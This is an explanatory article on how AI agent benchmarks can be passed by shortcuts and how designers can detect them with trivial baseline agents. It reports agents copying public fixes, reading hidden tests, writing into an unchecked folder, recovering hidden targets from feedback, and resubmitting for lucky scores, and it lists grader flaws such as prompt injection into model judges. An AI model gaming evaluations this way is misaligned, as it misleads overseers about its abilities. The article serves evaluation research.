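# Shortcuts in AI agent benchmarks: preventing trivial solutions and checking that agents use the intended information

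## What an agent benchmark measures and what counts as a shortcut

An agent benchmark tests an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over several steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as searching a website, editing a file or sending a message, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. The benchmark supplies tasks in a real or simulated setting and a way to score the results. Developers and researchers use the scores to compare agents. They also use them to judge what an agent can do, which requires more care. A written quiz with an answer key offers few ways to get a right answer besides knowing it, guessing it or having seen it before. But an agent has a whole environment to work in, and some routes through it are shortcuts, which lead to a passing score without the ability the designers meant to test.

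### The parts of a benchmark

In a small example task, an assistant on somebody's phone receives the message "book dinner for Friday", which is the instruction. The environment is the phone, with a calendar and a restaurant-booking app. The tools are the operations available to the agent: searching for restaurants, opening a day in the calendar, and making a booking. The persona is a description of a person, here the phone's owner, who is vegetarian and has a modest budget.

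The state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. On Friday the calendar has a work call from half past six to half past seven. A steakhouse and a noodle bar with cheap meatless dishes each have one table free at seven and one at eight. An expensive vegetarian restaurant has one at eight, and a cheap vegetarian café nearby is full. Only the noodle bar at eight suits this user. The diet, the budget, the call and the free tables together determine this choice. They are the intended information, meaning the facts the designer meant the agent to need in order to succeed.

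Each attempt at the task is a run, and the full record of its messages, tool calls and observations is the trajectory. A grader, which may be code or another model, marks the run as a pass or a fail. The score is usually the share of tasks passed, often over several runs, because the same agent behaves differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says it did from the outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

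Many benchmarks therefore grade the final state. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *A Matter of TASTE*. A task starts from an initial state *s₀* and a simulated user with instructions *u*. The designer works out a correct sequence of tool calls, and the state it leads to is the target, *s\**. A run passes if it ends in a state equivalent to *s\**, whatever path the agent took. For the dinner, *s\** is a database with one new booking, at the noodle bar on Friday at eight, and no other change. This is fair to agents that take a different route from the designer's, but it discards the evidence of how they reached the target. An agent that read the calendar and one that always books for eight o'clock would leave identical databases.

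The example has a close relative among real benchmarks. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, built 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, one of which is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent receives a history of 3,051 past events in the life of an invented user. The usual restaurant is there to find in the history. The time and the party size are not, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for them. (The dinner task avoids that complication: assume a table for one.)

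### Two senses of persona, two kinds of state

"Persona" has two meanings in this literature, and they need different tests. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where a model takes on an assigned character, from personalization, where a model serves a user with their own character. In an agent benchmark, the role-player is usually the user simulator, a language model that plays the person making the request.

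*MyPCBench* (2026) uses the personalization sense. Its Linux desktop belongs to one fictional owner, whose 679 calendar events and 32 restaurant reservations are available to the agent. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) uses the other sense. A model receives a profile and an existing task, then writes the opening request as that person would. The agent sees this request but never the original instruction. This is a useful test of whether an agent can cope with a curt or rambling requester, but not of whether it can look up a user's diet. Ning and colleagues combine both senses, since the agent reads the user's history while a hidden profile steers the simulated user. They instruct the simulator to answer only the question it is asked. In the dinner task, a chattier simulator that mentioned being vegetarian would reveal part of the intended information without the agent having to look it up.

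"State" is double too. One kind is environment state, such as the calendar entry and the free tables. The other is what the agent has stored about earlier dealings with the user. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, whose benchmark follows simulated users over four months, write the two as separate quantities with separate rules of change:

*W*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*W*ₜ, *y*ₜ)  and  *M*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

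Here *W* is the world, *M* is the memory, *x* is the user's message and *y* is what the agent delivers, including its tool actions. The rule *T* applies those actions to the world, so a booking changes *W*. The rule *A* is part of the agent's memory system and determines what the memory keeps from the exchange. *EvoMemBench* (2026) similarly defines memory state as a compact representation of useful information from past interactions, which the agent consults alongside its current observations. A benchmark's tools can also show the division between world and memory. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) has tools for finding shops and placing food orders, and another for querying a memory of the user's preferences.

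The user's persona may be recorded in the assistant's notes, in an app's data, or in both. For example, the assistant may have a note from March that the user eats no meat, and the booking app may hold two years of meatless orders. If a tester deletes only the note and the assistant's behaviour doesn't change, the tester has learned little, because the assistant could still read the orders.

### Task validity and outcome validity

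Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, analysed 17 widely used benchmarks and divided the question of whether to believe a score into two. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent in fact did the task. Together they form a chain:

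agent has the ability ⇔ agent does the task ⇔ grader reports success

Either link can fail while the other holds. Suppose the grader is perfect, but the booking app lists the noodle bar first, with eight o'clock already filled in. An agent that presses "confirm" without reading anything books the right dinner, and the grader correctly reports a success. Task validity still fails, because the task did not require the ability to fit a booking to a person and a calendar. To prevent this, when the agent has to ask for a detail, Ning and colleagues choose a value that differs from the app's pre-filled default if they can. Task validity also fails if the noodle bar is also full, because then even a careful agent cannot make a suitable booking, and its failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

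Even if the app shows its options in random order with nothing filled in, so that the task does need the ability, a grader that checks only whether a Friday booking exists will pass an agent that books the steakhouse at seven, in the middle of the work call. A grader that looks only for the noodle bar booking is slightly better, but an agent can still pass by reserving all five tables. Zhu and colleagues recommend that state checks cover irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones, which would catch the four surplus bookings. Graders can also be too strict. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task, and that the grader failed it even though its solution was better for the user.

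Results from *iPrefBench* illustrate how much an agent's score can depend on what the grader checks. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven agents, averaged 91.6% on criteria about whether it had carried out the required operation, such as making a reservation. It averaged 69.4%, 22 points lower, on the personal criteria, which check whether the reservation was the one this user wanted. It met every criterion, including the right restaurant, time and party size, on 47.7% of tasks. That figure is lower partly because one missed criterion fails the whole task.

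It can be hard to tell whether a fault lies in the task or in the grader. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They describe this in one place as a failure of task validity and in another as a breach of their checks on outcomes. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the fault depends on what "doing the task" means. If it includes looking up the ticket rules and refusing the request, the grader is at fault for passing an agent that did neither. If it means only leaving the database unchanged, the task is at fault because an agent can complete it by doing nothing.

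Designers who adopt these definitions also find outcome validity easier to support than task validity. In *SciVisAgentBench*, a benchmark for agents that visualize scientific data, Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue for outcome validity by comparing model graders with 12 human experts. For task validity, they point to a taxonomy that maps every task to the ability it is meant to test, but this mapping does not show that an agent needs that ability to pass.

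### When a score supports a claim

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only when the evaluation keeps that capability necessary for success. For tasks like the dinner, the relevant information must also be necessary. If an agent can pass without knowing the user's diet, the pass is no evidence that it took the diet into account.

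A score can therefore support one claim and not another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so anyone who uses the score has to state the intended inference and the conditions under which it holds. With the lax grader, a high score on dinner tasks is decent evidence that an agent can operate a booking app, but no evidence that it books what its user would want.

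Information can also be more or less necessary, because an agent that doesn't use it may still pass by luck. An agent that picks at random among the five free tables passes a fifth of the time. An agent that checks the calendar but ignores the persona has three tables left, all at eight, and passes a third of the time. An agent that knows the diet and the budget but never opens the calendar chooses between the noodle bar at seven and at eight, so it passes half the time. Only an agent that uses both the calendar and the persona passes every time.

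A 50% pass rate is high for an agent that skipped a step. Using twenty such tasks reduces the chance of guessing right on all of them to about one in a million, but only if the guesses are independent. If the designer put the calendar conflict at seven in all twenty tasks, an agent that knows the persona and habitually books late will pass them all without opening the calendar.

### What a shortcut is not

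A shortcut is a way to get a passing score that does not require the intended ability or the intended information. It is a property of the task and its grader, so it exists whether or not any agent uses it. People often confuse shortcuts with related problems that need different remedies.

Training data that contained the test is a separate problem from shortcuts. A model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers during training may repeat them from memory. New questions are the natural remedy, but they don't help when an app lists the right restaurant first. Shao and colleagues make this distinction in their audit, excluding as out of scope three runs in which the agent answered from memory without using a tool. Looking up the answer during the run does count as a shortcut, because the environment made the answer available. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination in *Cheating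 On AI Agent Evaluations*.

In an intermediate case, Li and colleagues based their simulated users on characters from two television comedies, and recognized that a model might guess a famous character's preferences without remembering anything from its sessions with the user. No test answers had leaked, but the stored memory, which was the intended information, was no longer strictly necessary. They therefore replaced the names, workplaces and places. A model predicted 53.2% of the preference settings correctly when it knew the source identity and 46.4% when given the anonymized profile, against a chance level of 45.2%. Anonymizing thus reduced an already small advantage over chance from 8 percentage points to 1.2.

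A task can also be easy without offering a shortcut. If the noodle bar were the only restaurant in town and the call were the only entry in the calendar, nearly every agent might read both and book correctly. The task would be useless for ranking good agents, but each pass would be genuine. Keren and colleagues list validity and difficulty as separate requirements for a benchmark.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that a task is sound either. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 tasks for command-line agents that no agent had passed honestly. In 14 the designer's own reference solution failed, in 8 the infrastructure kept breaking down, and 21 lacked evidence that they could be solved. Another 4 could be passed only by getting round the grader, so a task that no agent passes honestly can still have a shortcut. The remaining 78 held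 up as unsolved, 53 of them based on a single successful run of the reference solution.

Shortcuts are most easily confused with deliberate cheating, partly because official bodies define cheating differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word only for actions that are out of scope or against the rules, taken to reach a goal by a route the task should not permit. The term does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Hamin and Edelman, who write for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define cheating more broadly, as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is built, in a way that undermines the measurement. The center's fuller account, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses it, explains that this definition depends on what the evaluator intended, and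 that whether the model understood that intent is a separate question.

The wider view is more useful for judging a score, and even "exploits" implies more initiative than a shortcut requires. The agent that confirms the first restaurant on the list has broken no rule and tried nothing improper. It may choose the first option on every task and happen to be right on this one. Shao and colleagues make the more general point that searching, caching and reading files can fully comply with the rules and still invalidate a measurement. An agent can even benefit from a flaw without acting on it. In WildClawBench, one of the benchmarks they audited, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

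## Why agent benchmarks can be passed by shortcuts

Most shortcuts come from design choices that make sense for other reasons. Designers take tasks from public software projects because the problems there are real, and they write clear instructions so that each task has one right answer. Either choice can let an agent pass without the intended ability or information. The documented cases have six main causes, and one benchmark can have several.

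### The answer is within reach

SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, takes its tasks from the public history of open-source projects. For each task, somebody reported a bug, a developer fixed it, and the project has tests that confirm the fix. The benchmark's designers get a real problem, a reference solution and a grader with little work, but the solution is already public.

One task in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind, is to extend Open Library, an online book catalogue, so that it can import records from another database. The task's name contained the identifier of the public code change it was based on. Shao and colleagues found that the agent downloaded the project, looked up the change in its history and copied the finished files. In another task, on the automation tool Ansible, the corrected code and the hidden tests were already in the agent's container,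 the isolated environment in which it worked, and the agent read both. Such copying can inflate published scores. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories.

Agents can also pass tasks based on famous problems by submitting a published solution. In AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, an agent had to search for the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order. The task's metadata identified a publicly documented network with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that network, with no sign of a search, and got full marks.

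Blocking web access can stop agents from looking up answers, but designers of web-research benchmarks can't simply do this because their tasks require the web. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, is a set of 134 tasks on which agents can work for 12 hours or more. Its designers recorded the shortcuts that agents tried during construction and stress tests, then revised or dropped the affected tasks. In a finance task, an agent tried to find the target data online, but the block on network access stopped it.

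### The agent and the grader share an environment

The easiest place to test a program is the environment where the agent wrote it, because everything the program needs is already there. SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, works this way. Before the tests run, the harness (the software that runs the benchmark) restores the test files on its list. But Wang and colleagues point out that it leaves other files the agent has added, and that these can change the test results the grader relies on. They think this design should change, because a small fix to the code would still leave the agent and the grader in the same environment.

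*EdgeBench* keeps the agent and the judge in separate containers, but an agent still found a shortcut in a programming task called autolifter. The checks against cheating skipped the folder that held the benchmark's own baseline program, and the agent could write to that folder. It moved in a solution that relied on an oracle, a ready source of correct outputs, and scored 0.980, compared with 0.121 for the best submission that followed the intended route.

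Separation is also not enough if the agent's answer can take control of the grader. Wang and colleagues describe graders that run part of the answer as code, and model graders that receive the answer in the middle of their instructions with nothing to mark where the instructions stop.

### The grader checks too little

Developers write a software project's tests to catch the mistakes they thought of, not to judge every program an agent might submit. In the 2025 talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu explains that incorrect code can pass SWE-bench when no test runs the faulty branch of the program. Adding tests changed 24% of the ranks in the leaderboard's top 50, so the weak tests had distorted comparisons between agents as well as their scores.

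Text answers raise a similar problem. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the grader for many tasks only checks that the agent's answer contains the expected words. This avoids failing a correct answer because of its phrasing, but it can also pass an answer that lists many possibilities, if one of them is right. Some graders even pass an empty answer, as in WildClawBench.

### The tasks are predictable

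Many benchmark designers generate tasks with a program, which gives them as many tasks as they need, each with a known answer. But the program's output has regularities, and an agent may be able to use these instead of the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

Shao and colleagues demonstrated a shortcut on one task in MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The task was causal discovery, which means working out from measurements of several variables which ones cause which. The direction is hard to determine because data may show that rain and wet pavements occur together without showing which causes the other. However, the task's data generator listed every variable after its causes. An agent that assumes this order only has to decide which earlier variables help predict each later one, which it can do with ordinary regression. Using the order raised the score from 0.018 to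 0.639. Shuffling the variables before the agent sees them would remove the shortcut.

A reviewer who read only the submitted code would probably take the shortcut for a modelling choice, because researchers often make assumptions about causal structure. The reviewer would have to know how the generator orders its variables to recognize the shortcut.

A second demonstration used a timing test in which the agent had to write a fast routine for balancing work between the parts of a neural network. Because early runs of a program are often slow, the harness took the common precaution of running the routine three times before timing it, but it used the same inputs each time. The submitted routine stored its results during the warm-up runs and only looked them up in the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results for reuse is good programming practice, and it defeats this test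 only because the inputs repeat. Using new inputs for the timed run would fix the problem.

Shao and colleagues used their own judgement to rate, on a five-point scale, how hard different kinds of exposure are to detect. They rated predictable generators the hardest and public answers the easiest, although public answers accounted for most of the misleading runs they confirmed.

Fixed random numbers can make a task predictable too. An *EdgeBench* task on controlling a simulated two-legged walker at first scored every submission on the same episode, which made the scores repeatable. One run scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes. Unlimited randomness, however, can reward luck if an agent can submit many times and keep its best score. In a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed after recognizing that more variable results made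 a lucky high score more likely. The best of its 311 submissions scored 1,501, while the mean was 484. The designers now score tasks that involve chance using hidden sets of seeds.

### Feedback reveals the target

*EdgeBench* is meant to measure how well agents learn from experience, so its tasks have to provide informative feedback. In one fluid-dynamics task, the agent predicted the wake behind a cylinder, and after each submission the judge returned the absolute error on every hidden case. These exact errors reveal nearly everything about the target, because if a prediction is *p* and its error is *e*, the true value can only be *p* + *e* or *p* − *e*.

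The agent used more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden values and put them in a lookup table, which scored 1.000. The best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165. The designers' remedies included making revealing feedback less detailed and limiting how often an agent could submit. Both changes also give honest agents less to learn from, which is a drawback in a benchmark about learning.

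In the dinner task, an agent could also rely on feedback instead of the calendar. Suppose the booking app refuses any reservation that clashes with another appointment. The agent can then try reservations until one is accepted, without opening the calendar.

### The persona and the state are never needed

An agent can also pass because the task does not require the intended information. If the dinner request were "book a cheap vegetarian dinner for Friday at eight", the agent could succeed without opening the calendar or knowing anything about the user. Designers have good reason to write such requests, because a fully specified request has one right answer, which makes grading simple and fair.

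A request can reveal that the agent needs to look something up, even if it doesn't contain the answer. *DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) criticizes memory tests that use direct questions for this reason. (Rathi, Yadav and Singh work for Mem0, which sells memory systems for agents.) The paper argues that the hardest step for an agent is recognizing that it needs to recall something, and that a question such as "What messaging platform does the team use?" removes that step. An instruction to post an update in the team's channel requires the same fact without mentioning platforms.

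Rathi and colleagues also avoid phrases such as "the way I usually do it". In one of their tasks, the user writes, "I'm out early. Please order one small latte for pickup." The agent has to connect this with an earlier remark about going to a particular café on early mornings. "Out early" is still a cue, but a much weaker one than a request for the user's usual café would be.

Agents can also pass by using general knowledge instead of the intended information. In a pilot of *MemGym* (2026), a benchmark of memory over long tasks, agents without memory of earlier turns scored between 0.70 and 0.85. The tasks were about real entities, and the model already knew the answers. The designers replaced the real names and numbers with invented ones, and also repaired the verifier and the handling of retries. In the later run, agents scored 0.113 without memory and 0.808 with full memory. Because these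 changes were made together, the invented names and numbers may not explain the whole drop in the score without memory.

An agent can sometimes pass a benchmark by making a sensible guess. If most of the benchmark's users like cheap restaurants, an agent that always picks the cheapest will often be right without reading a persona. *PersonaTrail* (2026), in which agents infer a user's preferences from their browsing history, tested a rule that always chose the most frequent item in that history. The rule gave the right preference for 6.9% of single-hop queries and 13.2% of multi-hop ones, which require the agent to combine evidence. This check rules out only a crude guess, because the most frequent items were mostly clicks on things like search buttons and cookie banners. A rule that picked the most common brand or restaurant would be a tougher test.

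*AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that guessing fails. The researchers reviewed 480 web tasks by hand to confirm that each was ambiguous without the user's history. For example, a question about travel time has no single answer until the agent knows whether the user drives or cycles. Without any information about the user, six models passed between 7.3% and 9.2% of the tasks. When given the relevant preference, the best model rose from 7.7% to 82.9%, so most of its earlier failures came from not knowing the preference. The weakest reached only 40.8%, which suggests that it also had trouble operating the websites.

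### Two classifications of the flaws

Wang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues have each published a classification of these flaws. Wang and colleagues reviewed past incidents from a security point of view and derived eight flaw classes, which guide BenchJack, their automated auditor of benchmarks. Shao and colleagues developed HackDetect, a method for auditing completed runs, and classify exposures. An exposure is information or control that affects the score and that the benchmark leaves within the agent's reach by mistake. They list five sources of exposure:

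- Answer source: public or familiar material gives away the answer or most of it.
- Hidden state: the agent can read withheld files or labels, or a setting discloses a condition it was supposed to infer.
- Generation mechanism: a predictable order, seed or template lets the agent infer a hidden property.
- Interaction feedback: the evaluator's responses reveal hidden information.
- Evaluation pipeline: the grading process has a gap that rewards a substitute for the intended work, or gives credit to an invalid result.

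The eight flaw classes correspond to these sources only in part:

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Nearest exposure source |
|---|---|---|
| V1. Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or a process. | Evaluation pipeline, or hidden state if the agent can read withheld files |
| V2. Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution, locally or online. | Answer source if the solution is public, hidden state if it is in withheld files |
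| V3. Remote code execution into the evaluator | The grader executes data that the agent controls. | Evaluation pipeline |
| V4. LLM-judge prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer can act as instructions to a model grader. | Evaluation pipeline |
| V5. Weak string matching | A loose text comparison accepts answers that do not show success. | Evaluation pipeline |
| V6. Evaluation logic gaps | The grader checks something easier than the task itself. | Evaluation pipeline |
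| V7. Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on logs or results that the agent can influence. | Evaluation pipeline |
| V8. Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not require. | None alone, but it makes other exposures easier to reach |

Most of the flaw classes fall under the evaluation pipeline and none under the generation mechanism or interaction feedback, probably because the security approach concentrates on how an agent could interfere with grading. In the causal-discovery test, the grader worked correctly, and the problem was the order of the variables.

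Neither classification includes tasks that can be solved without the persona or the state. The closest category is Shao and colleagues' settings that disclose what the agent should infer, which would cover a booking form with eight o'clock already filled in. It would not cover a request that mentions the user's diet, or a task where the cheapest restaurant happens to suit the user, because nothing has been exposed by mistake in those cases. A designer could therefore fix every flaw on both lists and still have a test of personal assistants that an agent can pass without using the persona.

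### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Both classifications are mainly about scores that are too high, but some faults in SWE-bench Verified raised scores and others lowered them. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024. Expert software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and the company kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends that other developers stop too.

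By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details of implementation. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentioned.
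- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not request. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the share it found to be flawed, 59.4%, is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, which means that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were flawed.

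Models also passed tasks that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

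This memorization made the faulty tests more misleading. A narrow test requires details missing from the description, which a model can supply if it remembers the original fix. A good programmer who had never seen the fix would probably fail. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence of tests that accept incorrect solutions, but OpenAI reported tests that reject correct ones. The evidence that SWE-bench's tests can also be too lax comes from Zhu.

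OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement while it developed new tests. It had found fewer and milder signs of memorization there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. However, the Open Library and Ansible cases both come from SWE-bench Pro. An agent that doesn't remember a fix may still find it during the run.

### Why realism and ability add to the problem

Shao and colleagues argue that each step towards a more realistic test creates new shortcuts. An agent may be able to steer a simulated user or a model grader. A working environment contains files and leftover state that it could use, and an environment that responds to repeated attempts can reveal the target.

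Designers can't simply remove these features, because the real work depends on them. A programmer needs a project's history to understand its code, but the history may contain the fix. An agent that uses websites needs a browser, but the browser in WebArena could also open local files that revealed the task configurations. For the dinner task, a designer might add an inbox to make the phone more realistic. If a friend has written in a message there that the noodle bar at eight is the best choice, the agent no longer needs the calendar or the persona.

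More capable agents are likely to find more of these routes, because being good at searching files, spotting patterns and planning over many attempts helps an agent both do the intended work and discover what else raises the score. The agent in the fluid-dynamics task, for example, needed persistence and some algebra to recover the hidden values. If training or instructions push an agent to maximize its score, it may take the easier route even though nobody told it to get around the test. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a benchmark again when the agents change, even if the tasks stay the same.

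The evidence for this is more a set of examples than a measured trend. When Shao and colleagues compared two models on scientific research questions, they found no clear difference in how often shortcuts made a passing score misleading. Agents also don't use every available shortcut. One AutoLab task timed a sorting program on the same numbers in all five trials, so a program could have stored the first result and reused it. The agent wrote a genuine sorting program anyway, so its score was sound.

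## Running agents that ought to fail

The easiest way to look for shortcuts is to run a trivial agent, one that lacks the tested ability, and see which tasks it passes. For example, an agent that never opens the calendar should rarely book the right dinner. If it often does, the task or the grader has a flaw that lets it pass, and the designer can usually find the flaw by reading the tasks it passed. The simplest trivial agent takes a few lines of code and doesn't need a language model, yet few benchmark designers report having run one.

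### Four agents and how to run them

Four trivial agents cover many of the simple shortcuts:

- The do-nothing agent ends the run at once, with no tool calls and an empty reply. It passes when the starting state already counts as the finished state, or when the grader accepts an empty answer.
- The data-dumping agent puts everything its tools can reach into its reply. It passes when the grader only looks for the right words somewhere in the answer. For tasks that end in an action, the equivalent is an agent that takes every available action, such as reserving all five tables.
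- The commonest-answer agent always gives the response that is right most often across the benchmark, such as "the cheapest place, at eight". The designer should find that response on one half of the tasks and test it on the other half, because any answer is right for the task it came from.
- The instruction-only agent is a capable language model that sees the request but not the information the task is meant to require. It shows how far general knowledge and clues in the wording can take an agent.

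The instruction-only agent needs some care to set up. If it can't see which tables are free, it will fail the dinner task because it doesn't know the restaurants' names, and the designer will learn nothing about the calendar or the persona. It should have the list of tables and the booking tool, but not the calendar or anything about the user. (A removal test, which takes away one piece of information at a time, is a finer version of this.)

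The designer should run each agent on every task with the simulated user and official grader that real agents face, because a script that imitates the grader may not have its bugs. The designer should then read every task that a trivial agent passed and work out why. Agents that guess will pass some tasks by luck, so the designer has to compare their scores with chance, which is one in five for an agent that picks a table at random. The do-nothing agent isn't guessing, so each of its passes needs an explanation.

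A broken grader that rejects every run would also give all four agents zero, so the designer should run the reference solution too and confirm that it passes. The designer should repeat both checks after every repair.

### How an agent passed 19 airline tasks by doing nothing

In tau-bench, the agent works for an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. The grader compares the final database with the expected one. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contain required text.

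Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. A refusal leaves the database unchanged, and this task has no required text, so the grader gives the same score to an agent that checked the ticket and refused as to one that returned immediately without writing anything.

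The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and about 7 of the 115 retail tasks (6.0%). The data-dumping agent passed 40% and 9.6%. Printing data doesn't change the database, so it passed every task the do-nothing agent did, plus one more airline task and about four more retail tasks. Those extra tasks required trivial text, such as "4" or a string copied from the database, and the grader only checked that the text appeared somewhere.

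These scores are higher than those of some real agents. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that doing nothing also beat one of OpenAI's small reasoning models.

Repeating the runs doesn't expose the problem either. tau-bench measures reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of *k* independent runs. A real agent with a 50% chance of solving each task would score about 6% at *k* = 4. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any *k*, and the stricter measure makes it look better by comparison.

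*SABER* (2025) helps explain how an agent with no ability can outscore an agent with some ability. It separated the steps in tau-bench runs into those that change the environment and those that don't. For leading models, each additional deviation in a step that changes the environment reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Deviations in other steps had little or no effect. An agent that never changes the environment can't make the mistakes that lower the score most.

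### What later versions changed

The second version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), kept both original checks and added other criteria that a task can use, including tests of the final state and plain-language assertions about what the agent did.

An airline task reproduced in EvalScope's *τ²-bench* documentation shows how an assertion could help. A customer, Emma Kim, wants to cancel a reservation, possibly more than 24 hours after booking it. If the agent refuses, she replies that she was told she didn't need insurance. The task lists no expected actions and no information to communicate, so an agent that did nothing would pass both original checks. But the task also includes the assertion "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation." An agent that did nothing would therefore fail the task if the assertion counts towards the score, but the documentation doesn't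 specify whether it does.

The new telecom tasks, in which the agent helps a customer repair a phone connection, have a better safeguard. A program builds each task from three kinds of function: one creates the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode, another fixes it, and a third tests whether the phone works. Barres and colleagues verify that the tests succeed after the full solution and that the task remains unsolved until every part of the solution has run. The second check amounts to running a do-nothing agent on every task when it is created, and it also ensures that a partial fix doesn't pass. An agent could still pass by telling the customer to try every setting in turn, because the grader checks only the final state.

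In March 2026 Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, released a third version with more than 75 task fixes. Its *τ³-Bench* announcement describes corrections to expected actions and ambiguous tasks, and tighter evaluation criteria, but doesn't mention the do-nothing result. Anyone using the airline tasks should therefore run a do-nothing agent on their own copy before quoting a score.

The same applies to a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks on HAL, a leaderboard of agents run at Princeton University. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists faults in the other 24 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and answers that contradicted the policy, but does not list passing without any action. Depending on which tasks were removed, the clean set could contain anywhere from none to all of the 19 original tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, so such an agent could score anything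 from 0% to 73%. Real agents generally score higher on the clean set, with one at 83.1% in Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Better answer keys could explain this, but so could a larger share of tasks that need no action.

### Why subtracting the floor is wrong

The do-nothing score is often called a floor, but subtracting it from an agent's score is right only if the agent passed every task that needs no action. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 19 need no action, so an agent that passed 25 would get credit for 6 after the subtraction. If it failed some of those 19, it passed more than 6 of the tasks that need action.

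A real agent can fail those tasks by doing something it shouldn't, such as giving in to the customer and issuing the refund. If it failed all 19, its 25 passes came from the other 31 tasks. The number it solved there is therefore between 6 and 25, or between 19% and 81% of them. Two invented agents with the same total illustrate the difference:

| Agent | Passed of the 19 tasks that need no action | Passed of the other 31 | Total of 50 |
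|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Cautious | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| Compliant | 4 | 21 | 25 |

The cautious agent almost never does anything wrong, but it completes few requests. The compliant agent completes most of the requests it should and many that it shouldn't. An airline would want to know which agent it was getting, but it couldn't tell from the score, because subtraction gives both a 6.

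Real agents do fail tasks that they could pass by doing nothing. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* lists agents at 32.0% and 35.6% on the original 50 tasks, below the do-nothing score. The first agent passed 16 tasks on average, so it must have failed at least 3 of the 19 that a do-nothing agent passes. Subtracting the do-nothing score would give it minus 6 points, which is meaningless as a measure of ability.

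Reporting the two groups separately avoids this. It also keeps the information that deleting the 19 tasks would lose. Passing one of those tasks is weak evidence, because an agent that did nothing would also pass, but failing one usually means that the agent made a change the policy forbids. Each figure is noisier, though, because it covers fewer tasks. In the version of τ²-bench from Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations maintained by the UK government's AISI, GPT-5 passed 58% of the 50 airline tasks, with a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. The same pass rate on 31 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points.

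### Repairing a task whose right answer is to refuse

Benchmarks should include tasks that the agent ought to refuse, because an assistant that grants every request is dangerous. Checking that the agent refuses these tasks stops the silent agent from passing them, but an agent that answers every request with "I'm sorry, I can't do that" would still pass. This always-refusing agent is worth adding to the four above whenever a benchmark has such tasks.

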